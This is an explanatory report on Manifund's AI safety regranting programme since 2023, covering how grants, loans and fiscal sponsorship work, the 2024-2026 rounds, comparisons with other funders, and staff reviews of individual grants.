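# Manifund's AI safety regranting since 2023 and Austin Chen's reviews of its grants

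## How Manifund moves money to AI safety projects

Manifund is a small US charity that helps other people's projects raise money. Many of these projects are in AI safety, the research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Anyone can post or fund a proposal on Manifund's public site, in a listing called the open call. It also gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who each pick projects using their own judgement. A grant from one of these budgets is called a regrant. By late 2026, Manifund counted $18 million paid to 520 projects, including $5.64 million through regrantors.

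### Origins

Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder and chief executive, worked at Google and at the software startup Streamlit before co-founding Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Manifund began as a side project of Manifold Markets, and its legal name is still Manifold for Charity. It was first meant to let Manifold's traders donate their winnings. Around April 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, approved $500,000 for the idea, before FTX collapsed that November.

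Manifund began in January 2023 with a small grants round for Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He wanted to run the round with impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a charitable project. Chen and the programmer Rachel Weinberg built the first site in under two weeks, then waited about six months while the grantees did their work. During that time Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, asked whether they would organise regranting in the Future Fund's style and introduced them to a donor.

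That donor, who stayed anonymous, gave $1.5 million. When Manifund launched the programme in mid-2023, it planned to give away about $2 million in six months, compared with the roughly $100 million the Future Fund had distributed in the same length of time. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, written later that year, lists a total of $2.4 million raised: the donor's money, $500,000 from the Future Fund, and $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Manifund did not use the Future Fund money for regrants. It had spent about $120,000 of it on the prediction-market scheme, would not rule out other uses for the rest, and called the ethical questions "somewhat thorny".

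Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that Chen had hired Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research, who had served a prison sentence for her part in the FTX fraud. Chen wrote of feeling "a keen debt" to FTX's Future Fund. Cate Hall commented that the decision was terrible judgement and that she expected it to hurt other organisations too. Ellison had started on 13 July and published as "Carol" until September, so some of Manifund's 2026 writing is hers, not Chen's.

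### From proposal to payment

A donor gives money to Manifund and either names the regrantors who should get it or lets Manifund decide the split. After that, the donor can't veto individual grants. Manifund's *Ways to give* argues that a veto would take up donors', regrantors' and grantees' time without making the grants much better.

Regrantors find projects through the open call or their own contacts. At launch, Manifund expected most regrants to start with a conversation between the regrantor and the applicant. The regrantor decides on an amount and writes up the reasons. Manifund then publishes both parties' names, the project description, the amount and the write-up on its site. Because these details are public, Manifund refers applicants who need confidentiality to funders like SFF.

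Manifund's staff then check that the project is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission. Manifund sets no official limit on cause area. Registered charities and individuals qualify, companies may qualify after a closer look, and political campaigns and lobbying generally do not. Regrantors may fund projects they advise, subject to a stricter check, but generally may not pay their own salaries. Manifund can refuse a grant for any reason, though it expects to usually defer to the regrantor.

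The recipient also signs Manifund's *Grant Agreement*. Under the July 2026 version, the charity has received only a recommendation when the recipient signs, and it can still decline to pay. The recipient must spend the money on the named project, get written consent for any substantive change and return what is left over. If the recipient misuses the grant, misleads the charity or stops work, Manifund can demand repayment. If progress is unsatisfactory, it can reclaim at most the unspent balance. Progress reports are due every six months, but only if Manifund asks for them. Once Manifund approves the grant, the money appears in the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient can withdraw it to a bank.

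### Fiscal sponsorship and the 5%

US donors can deduct gifts to registered charities, known as "501(c)(3)" organisations. Independent researchers and newly founded groups don't have this status. This is the biggest problem for donors who give from a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already set aside for charity, because most of these funds pay out only to registered charities. Manifund thinks many of the best regrants go outside registered charities, to fund travel costs, career changes, independent researchers and very young organisations.

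The standard way around this is fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives the donation and pays it out to the project. The Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*, guidance from a Minnesota funder, requires an agreement that leaves the sponsor with complete discretion and control over the funds. Manifund's right to turn down a grant that a regrantor has recommended serves the same purpose.

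As sponsor, Manifund collects signatures, makes the bank transfers and sorts out the ones that fail. Alexander handled the payouts for his first grant round himself in 2021, concluded that "Sending money is terrible," and handed Manifund the payouts for his later rounds.

Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for this service. It could raise money for its running costs separately, but it prefers a fee because donors who decline to pay show that they think the service is worth less than it costs. The rate is low for fiscal sponsorship. OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers* (2026) gives average fees of 12% where the project is legally part of the sponsor ("Model A") and 7% where the sponsor makes grants to a separate recipient ("Model C"). Manifund's contracts disclaim any employment or agency relationship, so they appear to be Model C.

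### Loans and investments in companies

When Manifund funds a business, it prefers an investment or a loan to a gift, especially for six-figure sums, because it argues that companies spend more carefully when they owe something back. The main user of this route is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled fund that JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. Manifund's account page for the fund, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, lists a total of $4.6 million to 46 projects since 2024.

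Equistamp, one company that sought such money, supplies engineers who build tests of AI systems for clients such as METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Equistamp's *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure*, the firm was profitable but paid its staff weekly while clients took 30 to 180 days to pay, and with $192,000 in the bank it was turning work away. AISTOF invested $400,000 through a SAFE, a contract that gives the investor shares when the company next sells stock. The valuation is capped at $8 million, so the $400,000 should convert into about 5% of the company, or more if the valuation is lower. A commenter on the proposal called the deal a business loan disguised as a grant, but apologised after Chris Canal, Equistamp's chief executive, replied that the firm would have preferred a loan and that a US government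 lending programme had rejected it because his co-founder is a British citizen.

The $350,000 went into Seldon Labs, which runs an accelerator that invests in AI security startups. Seldon wanted to take on five to ten teams in early 2026, again through a SAFE. When a commenter asked what difference the first batch had made, co-founder Esben Kran cited, among other things, his own estimate that the startups had raised at least $565,000 of investment they would not otherwise have raised. Chen approved the deal, noting that the first cohort had worked out of Mox, a San Francisco workspace that Manifund runs, so Manifund was vetting a group it already knew well and hosted.

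Ink & Switch, a software research lab with a contract under the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, got a $400,000 loan. According to Chen's approval note on Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the lab must repay the same sum without interest after 24 months, or double if another company buys it.

Repayments and profits return to the funder's Manifund balance and can fund further grants. If Ink & Switch repays on time, AISTOF will have gone without $400,000 for two years and can then spend all of it again. A SAFE that returns nothing costs the fund as much as a grant of the same size.

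### The case for regranting

Manifund made its fullest argument for the model with the 2025 programme, saying that it could, when necessary, get money into a bank account less than a week after a regrantor's recommendation. This was an advantage over funders who take months, but it has since shrunk. In Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders as of 1 November, the training organisation BlueDot Impact reports taking an average of five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000.

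A regrantor also decides alone and answers for the result in public. Manifund expects this to produce bolder grants than a committee would, since committees tend to drop whatever one member dislikes. Ozzie Gooen replied to the 2023 launch that he did his best grantmaking in a team. He had served on the Long-Term Future Fund, where managers score proposals and average their votes. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, written by a first-round regrantor, gives mixed evidence. Having a budget made the regrantor examine the reasoning behind each donation more carefully, but the regrantor also noticed others deferring to that reasoning in their comments. A project supported by three regrantors may therefore rest on one person's assessment.

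Regrantors can also use private knowledge. A regrantor may have worked with a young researcher whom no foundation has heard of, and can offer money before the researcher thinks of applying. This helps only if regrantors know different people from the foundations and from each other. Commenters raised this issue in 2023, and Manifund conceded that its first group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric". By 2025 it listed geographic spread among its criteria for choosing regrantors. Some of the 2023 commenters also objected that Chen and Weinberg, by then married, each held a $50,000 budget. Chen answered that they needed to use their own product to improve it, and that the main donor had known in advance.

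The published reasons for grants are also useful to people who have never donated through Manifund. In 2024, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made an $8,000 regrant towards Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research. Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Manifund says this led Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, to pay for the rest. Manifund also thinks regrantors' public comments helped the research group Timaeus raise money from SFF.

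### Part-time and full-time grantmakers

One objection to regranting is that professional grantmaking organisations already exist. Their staff see more proposals, can compare them side by side and have colleagues who can check references. Manifund suggests that regrantors ideally spend five hours or more a month on grantmaking.

Manifund responded to this when raising money for 2026. It argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000, but did not claim that regrantors are better judges. If every funder starts with the best opportunity it knows and works down its list, a professional with $20 million to place ends up far down the list, while someone with $100,000 funds only the one or two things they know best. The amateur's average grant can then be worth more than the professional's last one, even if the professional would judge any given proposal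 more accurately.

Regranting loses its advantage if the professional would have funded the amateur's favourite anyway, because the regrant then only frees $100,000 for the professional's next choice. For this reason, Manifund steers regrantors away from organisations that have already raised $1 million or more. The argument for regranting also weakens as budgets grow. The more ambitious of Manifund's plans for 2026 would start fifteen proven regrantors on $200,000 each, and the second $100,000 would need a separate justification.

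Manifund supports the reply with a list of regrants that turned out well, but any funder that has made a few hundred grants could produce such a list. A proper test would compare all the regrants from a given year, including the failures, with the grants that only just cleared a professional funder's bar that year. The assessors would not know who had funded each project. They would need to estimate what each project would have done without the money, and to count the regrantors' time. Even then, a single enormous success could decide the result, so one year would probably not be enough. Funders seldom reveal which of their grants were marginal, so an outsider would find this comparison hard to run.

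The reply's other argument is that regranting is easier to expand. A foundation that wants to give away more has to hire, train and manage people, while Manifund can give someone a modest budget and raise it if their grants look good. This seems right, but it depends on somebody being able to tell good grants from bad ones fairly soon after they are made.

### Manifund's size

Manifund's bulletin allows a rough comparison with other funders. Staff numbers cover AI safety work only.

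| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not published | $200M | 18 |
| SFF | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| AISTOF | about $15M | not published | $40M | 1 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (now Transformative AI Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

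Many of these figures are estimates. Coefficient's $409 million is the sum of two of its public grant lists, which omit some large AI grants, and AISTOF's total is mostly guesswork. The rows also overlap, since AISTOF sent $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025.

On these figures, Manifund moved about 1.5% of what Coefficient did. Regranting through Manifund was smaller still, at $2 million that year. The average Manifund project received around $41,000, compared with $1.8 million for the average Coefficient grant. SFF also delegates more money than Manifund does, giving about 40 "speculators" $400,000 to $500,000 each to commit between its main rounds, or some $20 million in all.

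The growth that most of these funders expect depends partly on how well AI companies do. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Coefficient's money, had large financial stakes in AI.

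## The 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds in the public grant records

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* is a public dashboard of every regrant, showing who funded what, when and often why. In July 2026 it listed 331 grants, totaling $5.1 million, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. It has no entry for results, so readers can't use it to check whether a project finished its work or whether another funder would have paid for it.

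Manifund's *Trace* applies the same idea to the whole field, gathering AI safety grants from public sources into one database. Its coverage depends on what funders publish. Manifund reports that Trace puts AISTOF's total giving at $47 million but can itemise only 9% of it.

### 2024

Manifund says it has run regranting every year since 2023, but 2024 is the hardest round to reconstruct. The dashboard lists $2.0 million and 146 grants under the 2025 cycle, which began in April 2025, leaving about $3.1 million and 185 grants for all earlier rounds. The anonymous donor and SFF had given $1.9 million by late 2023, so at least $1.2 million probably came from other sources, though it is unclear who gave it.

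A few regrants have firm 2024 dates. In January, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 towards a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge. According to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Joel Becker, who later joined METR, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a total of $37,000 over 2023 and 2024 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Nanda's $8,000 regrant for Leech's survey also dates from 2024. Manifund's people page lists Tristan Hume, Adam Gleave, Aschenbrenner and several others as regrantors but gives no dates.

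A more exact second-hand figure for 2024 is probably wrong. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* (2026), an automated fact-check on a reference site, compared a claimed 2024 budget of $1.4 million with a list of 13 regrantors' budgets. It gave their total as about $1.575 million, but the budgets it quotes (one each of $350,000, $200,000 and $150,000, two of $125,000 and eight of $100,000) add up to $1.75 million. Manifund also lists 13 regrantors for 2025, and the smallest budget it announced that year was $100,000, so the list appears to be from the 2025 programme, labelled with the wrong year.

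### 2025

Manifund had raised $2.25 million from unnamed donors when it announced the 2025 round, and it introduced ten regrantors: Nanda, Becker, Lisa Thiergart, Lauren Mangla, Aidan O'Gara, Gavin Leech, Marius Hobbhahn, Thomas Larsen, Tamay Besiroglu and Richard Ngo. The dashboard shows a budget of $2.1 million, of which regrantors had spent $2.0 million by mid-2026. Manifund's 5% charge would account for most of the gap between the amount raised and the budget, since $2.25 million less 5% is $2.14 million.

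The names are harder to reconcile. Thiergart, O'Gara and Besiroglu made no grants in the dashboard's index. Seven people outside the first ten did, which makes 14, although Manifund later wrote of 13. Two of the 14, Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman, gave only $100 each. Adding up the index gives these approximate totals for the other twelve:

| Regrantor | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 |
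| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $215,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 |

Nanda, Becker and Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, gave half the money between them, so donors to the general pool relied heavily on these three people's judgement. Kidd and Chen made nearly half of the grants, but these were small and made up only 15% of the money.

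O'Gara already made grants at Longview, and Manifund mostly avoided inviting people with other money to give. It made an exception for him because a regranting budget would let him make small or unusual grants that Longview would not. The 2025 records list no grants from him, so they don't help in judging whether professional grantmakers make good regrantors.

### Where the 2025 money went

Manifund's stated aim for the round was to seed early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants, 86 were in that range and totaled about $1.25 million. Another 54 were smaller and totaled less than $100,000. The remaining six were larger and totaled $645,000, almost a third of the money. The mean grant was just under $14,000 and the median about $6,500.

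Regrantors often support each other's choices. The 146 grants went to 88 projects, and the eight with the largest combined grants received 56% of the money.

| Project | Total | Regrantors | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Nanda, $200,000 |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | Becker, $150,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Bates and Mangla, $50,000 each |
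| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Ngo, $100,000 |
| Film on gradual disempowerment | $100,000 | 2 | Leech, $97,000 |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Becker, $72,000 |
| Acausal research | $80,000 | 3 | Larsen, $40,000 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | Nanda, $60,000 |

Half of these look like the early projects Manifund had in mind. Lyptus is a young research group in Sydney, and Becker backed it alone. The film dramatises how people might gradually lose influence to AI. The acausal project studies how AI systems might cooperate with others they can't communicate with, by reasoning about what the others would do. The fellowship pays people to start blogging about AI.

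The other four, which received $712,000 in total, already had track records. Forethought studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, and Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, credited it with shaping his research. Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference venue. Apart trains new researchers and was about to run out of money. AI Digest publishes interactive explainers of what AI can do.

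Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, acknowledged the mismatch when he gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. He had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, where an AI system pursues hidden goals, but thought Lighthaven was worth supporting anyway. Larsen and Mangla argued that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual funders. Manifund allows for this in its guidance, acknowledging that the largest funder sometimes sees a good opportunity but can't take it for reasons such as reputation. This is a reasonable defence of funding Lightcone, but it differs from the argument that regranting helps spot unknown people early.

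Forethought is harder to classify. Nanda wrote that he had asked it to apply, and Manifund wants regrantors to take that kind of initiative. But Forethought already influences researchers at Anthropic, so professional funders are likely to know about it. Bates thought it was somewhat short of funding. If so, the $365,000 may have paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, but the dashboard alone doesn't show whether it did.

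The 80 projects below the top eight received an average of about $11,000. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inner workings of language models, got about $18,000 from Nanda, Kidd and Chen to keep it going between larger grants. Kidd paid $502 for someone to travel from China to ControlConf, a conference on keeping AI systems under control. *Out of This Box*, a musical about AI safety, received $10,000 from Kidd and Chen. Four regrantors gave a total of $1,150 to an experiment on orexin, a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness, to see if people could manage with less sleep.

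A $502 travel grant would barely be worth a foundation's time to process, so regranting probably differs most from other funding in these small payments, though they account for very little of the money. A donor who mainly wanted to fund such grants would have done better to give to Kidd's budget than to the general pool.

### Projects outside the regranting budgets

Regranting makes up less than half of the money that passes through Manifund. From January to 1 November 2026, the site moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects, including $2.77 million from AISTOF.

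Manifund also handles other people's funding rounds. grantmaking.ai, a project that aims to build a public directory of AI safety funding opportunities, distributed $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi in mid-2026. It chose 33 of 581 applications, with grants averaging about $30,000. Its first reviewers were the regrantors Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch. Abramovitch also leads the Falcon Fund, which has a budget of $500,000 for grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000. It had made five grants totaling $140,000 by late September.

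In a Manifund post, Chen described raising $1.5 million for his own project, Surplus. It is a three-month incubator for software startups that Manifund runs with Mox, its workspace in San Francisco. He argued that charities newly rich from AI money would need companies to buy services from.

Mox is the clearest example of Manifund funding its own work. It opened in February 2025. In a March 2026 review of its first year, Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says* (2026), reported that Mox had 183 active members, 15 private offices and four floors of space, and had hosted 377 events. These included a question session with the state senator behind California's AI safety law and a 300-person randomised trial of whether AI tools make programmers more productive. Five fellowships and startup programmes had also used the building.

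Mox first proposed budgets of $1.6 million to $3.6 million a year, but spent at a rate of about $1.2 million. Manifund provided $500,000, Craig Falls and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave another $300,000, and Mox earned $600,000 from members, offices, programmes and events.

For 2026, it forecast $1.4 million in revenue and $1.5 million in costs, but asked donors for at least $450,000 and said it could use $1.2 million. The newsletter also expects costs to settle at around $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year. With the same revenue, the shortfall would be about $400,000, which is much closer to the minimum request than the $100,000 gap in the annual budget.

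Manifund checks someone else's decision when it reviews an ordinary regrant, but it owns Mox, pays for it and wrote the review of its first year. Charities routinely spend money on their own programmes, and the 2025 index contains no grant to Mox, so regrantors' budgets from that cycle did not pay for it. Still, $500,000 is a quarter of what all the regrantors gave away in that cycle. According to the newsletter, Mox is cheaper to run than other AI safety hubs such as Constellation and Lighthaven, but it doesn't give the other hubs' costs.

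The $600,000 in outside income is better evidence of demand for the space than the attendance figures, because customers chose to pay for it. But a donor can't infer from it how much AI safety work happened because of Mox, since some members would have done the same work from another office.

Chen discloses personal ties when he funds people he knows. In a later Manifund comment, he recommended $1,500 for Rachel Shu's attempt to build a company run by AI, and noted that Shu was the former director of Mox and had once been his housemate. This disclosure lets readers discount his opinion, but no one without such a tie had to approve the choice.

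### The plan for 2026

Manifund set a minimum of $2 million and a target of $5 million for its 2026 round. At the minimum, 10 to 15 regrantors would get $100,000 each, plus top-ups for those making promising grants. At the target, 15 proven regrantors would get $200,000 each and 20 others would get $50,000 each. These starting budgets add up to $4 million, leaving up to $1 million for top-ups and fees.

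In a follow-up post, Manifund named 34 people it would like as regrantors. If it raised the smaller sum, $2 million, each would get $50,000, less than under its earlier plan. Many had agreed, but Manifund did not yet know whether others were interested. Fifteen of the 34 had been regrantors before. The others include Jesse Hoogland, Rob Long and Jordan Schneider, who founded organisations that Manifund supported early, the investor Ivan Bercovich, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked on state AI laws. Manifund also now welcomes grantmakers from Coefficient, Longview and the Swiss funder Macroscopic, which it was cautious about doing in 2025.

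Rewarding people whose past grants look good is sensible, but it tends to keep money within the networks Manifund already reaches. The list's category for people whose contacts would bring in other fields, countries or age groups contains one name, Noah Birnbaum, a student on leave to work at Constellation. Manifund admits that it needs more people in this category.

Smaller budgets might also help. If regrantors' first choices are their best ones, 34 people with $50,000 each should find more good grants than 17 with $100,000 each. They would also have less reason to send six-figure sums to established organisations. But Manifund would have to choose and support twice as many people.

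Manifund has also added self-funded regrantors. Several of its earlier regrantors worked at AI companies and knew what to fund, but had little cash until they could sell their shares. Manifund now invites such people to pay for part of their own budgets. Manifund's *why self fund your regranting* extends the offer to anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026. It also suggests that donors try agreeing in advance to buy finished work, as one did in a $10,000 deal for three long essays.

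The AI researcher Leo Gao tested the idea with a microgrants programme, launched the same day he showed Chen the plan. Gao asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to fund. By the time Chen described the programme, Gao had made ten grants of $10,000, mainly for technical safety work. The sample is small, but it shows that a donor who knows what they want to fund can start very quickly when someone else handles the payments.

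Manifund had not published a total for the 2026 pool by early December. The $7.05 million for the whole site cannot stand in for that total because it includes AISTOF's money and direct donations. All-time regrants rose from $5.1 million in July to $5.64 million late in the year, so regrantors were still giving, but some of the increase may have come from money left over from 2025 or from self-funded regrantors.

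### Dependence on AI company valuations

The plan assumes that a lot of money from AI companies' staff will soon reach safety work. Chen argued this in a 2025 talk at The Curve, an AI conference. His notes, Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety and predicted that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon become available. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a further $40 billion a year to two stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public.

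Chen raised the opposite risk, a possible crash, in a question he wrote for a strategy summit in October 2026 and published in late November with comments from about five people. One commenter had asked Claude, which put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Another passed on a view from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would drag down the whole economy. Donors with no AI shares could then lose money too.

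One reply was that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. This is right if valuations fall because progress has slowed. Chen agreed that this would probably be the cause, but pointed out that the government might instead shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system. Anthropic's staff would then have less to give while AI development carried on elsewhere.

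Self-funded regranting is especially exposed to that scenario because the same people supply the judgement and the money, and both may depend on one employer. A stock market listing lets staff reduce the risk by selling shares and moving the proceeds into a donor-advised fund. Unlike a promise to give later, this secures the money for charity whatever happens to the company.

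## Reviews of individual grants

Manifund's dashboard has no entry for results, but its staff have twice assessed old grants in writing. Shortly after naming its 2025 regrantors, Manifund published a review by Jesse Richardson, who had just joined from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Richardson chose three regrants that had gone well and three that had suited the programme less well, and Chen added comments. In 2026, while raising money for the next round, Manifund listed what it considered its best early grants.

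Richardson described the 2025 verdicts as "low-confidence, hot takes". They favour early projects that needed money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) might miss, and cases where the regrantor had unusual expertise. A grant to a good project could therefore get a poor verdict.

### Timaeus

In mid-2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues proposed a six-month project to find out whether "developmental interpretability" was worth pursuing. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Hoogland's group wanted to study how a network's internal structure forms during training, and suspected that much of it forms in sudden jumps called phase transitions. According to their Manifund proposal, they had no other funding yet but had applied to SFF.

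Evan Hubinger gave the most, and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd brought the total to $143,200. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson called this the "sweet spot for regranting", because donors could know that Hubinger was a good researcher without knowing which of his former students deserved money.

The group launched as Timaeus in October 2023, and SFF gave it $455,000 later that autumn. Hoogland told Richardson that the Manifund money let the team start months earlier, and was "pretty sure" that the public endorsements helped significantly in winning the SFF grant. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got that grant anyway. Since the SFF application came before the regrants, the safest reading is that Manifund gave the team a head start of a few months. It may have done more, but the only evidence for that is the opinion of Hoogland, whose team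 received the money.

Richardson also judged the research a success, citing numerous papers, a conference and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but admitted to understanding the field only shallowly. Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, was more cautious when giving Timaeus $50,000 for follow-up work. Gleave praised how well the team had carried out its plans but did not understand the underlying mathematics well enough to judge the approach, and recalled other elegant theories of neural networks that had explained little. Gleave had these doubts despite being an informal adviser to Timaeus and therefore inclined to like its work.

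The follow-up project sought $670,000 and raised $80,680. In Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, Timaeus reported that two of the four planned studies had fed into papers. It never built the third study's detector for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), though other researchers succeeded with a similar idea. It did not attempt the fourth study.

By then Timaeus had merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Four of the seven founders named in Resolution's launch post came from Timaeus and the other three from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the funding is guaranteed and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) counts this as a 53-fold return on the first regrants.

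### ChinaTalk

Joel Becker and Hubinger gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, which then had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year. Becker supported it because he thought philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly for lack of expertise and partly because of the politics. The money let the founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting.

By the time of Manifund's review, the newsletter had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and had a team of six. Richardson was most impressed that it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before January 2025, when the company's progress surprised most of the West. The regrants roughly equaled a year's budget, so they probably mattered, but growing public interest in Chinese AI would have brought in some of the new readers anyway.

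The verdict on this grant also depended on the date of the review. When Becker first reviewed his own grants, ChinaTalk was the one that had not attracted much money from others. It now lists Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Anthropic among its past funders.

### The Shallow Review of AI Safety 2024

Gavin Leech's survey lists AI safety research projects, with their aims, staff and funding. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech offered a basic update for $8,000, or 80 hours of work, and more thorough versions for up to $17,000. Neel Nanda funded the basic update because he doubted that much had changed since 2023, and Kidd's contribution brought the regrants to $9,000.

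The survey came out on 29 December 2024. Leech reported that only one entry had needed notable corrections, which he called weak evidence of accuracy. The survey got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the 2023 edition. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant knowing this, but noted that Nanda was less enthusiastic.

Manifund's account of who else paid has changed. Richardson's draft of *Reviewing AI safety regranting* described the regrants as "followed by OpenPhil support". The published version described them as "nudging OpenPhil & others to donate". By 2026, Manifund was writing that one of Chen's forum posts had led Coefficient Giving to "fund the rest".

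Matt Putz, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that the forum post had brought the survey to his attention. But he also wrote that Leech had already raised about $10,000, and Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a grant of only $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000, and Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the $26,000 total. The later claim may come from confusion with the next edition, since Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* credits Coefficient Giving as its funder.

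Putz added that the project would have qualified for one of Open Philanthropy's own programmes. Chen replied that this had not been obvious from outside. He had assumed that Open Philanthropy mostly made grants of $100,000 or more and would take three months to decide. Money for Leech's survey was therefore available elsewhere, and Manifund mainly contributed by getting the survey started and making it visible.

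### Three poor fits

Chen stressed that the other three grants in Manifund's review weren't bad, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. But the recipients might well have got funding without regranting. Chen compared the best regrants to angel investments, the first money into an unproven company, and these three to top-ups for companies everyone already knew were good.

**Epoch AI.** Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark, or standard test of AI systems. Epoch kept the details confidential so that nobody could publish the idea first. Richardson objected that other funders could learn little from such a sparse proposal, that the sum was large, and that Epoch already had plenty of support. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a total of $1 million in general support from two other donors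 in the same month, which backs up the last point.

Richardson also worried that the benchmark would speed up AI development, because companies can train models on tasks whose answers they can check. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch's earlier mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had sole access to most of it. Aschenbrenner argued that credible tests of how close AI was to automating AI research would help policymakers. Both effects are plausible, but an outsider could not weigh them without knowing what the benchmark contained or who would own it. In Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, Chen passed on Aschenbrenner's estimate that the full benchmark would be ready around summer 2025, when Epoch could say more. Almost two years after that comment, the grant's page had no report on results.

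Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a site for AI safety articles run by his organisation, the Center for AI Safety. In Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, he disclosed that he would advise the project, and he later became its editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the first articles but pointed out that donors who admire the center's work can give to it directly. Donors to Hendrycks's regranting budget are paying for his ability to find good work elsewhere.

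Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion because the site was only two weeks old. He thought his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark, a test of hazardous knowledge, was a fairer example because it had similar features and had been around longer. This is a good defense of the projects' value, but Richardson had objected to whose projects they were. By 2026 Manifund seemed less concerned, and its *Who we'd like as regrantors* cites both grants in recommending Hendrycks for another budget.

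**SaferAI** is a nonprofit that works on standards for managing AI risk and rates how well AI companies manage that risk. Gleave gave it $100,000 in February 2025, about a quarter of his budget. Richardson thought that SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced for an organisation growing so fast, and that money alone wouldn't fix this.

Richardson took this concern largely from Gleave, whose write-up on Manifund warned that rapid growth under inexperienced leaders would probably strain the organisation. Public write-ups are more useful when regrantors are this frank, but regrantors who see their frank comments quoted as reasons against a grant may write less next time.

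Gleave stood by the decision, telling Manifund that very few EU policy groups had gained any traction and that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money. This is a strong defence, since Richardson wanted regrantors to find opportunities that Open Philanthropy would miss. SaferAI later reported using the grant for general support and to hire two machine learning researchers, but gave no details of how its managers had coped.

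### Chen's warning signs

Chen drew four warning signs from these cases: the grant is for $100,000 or more, the recipient is an established organisation with lots of money, only one regrantor backs the grant, and that regrantor is extremely busy.

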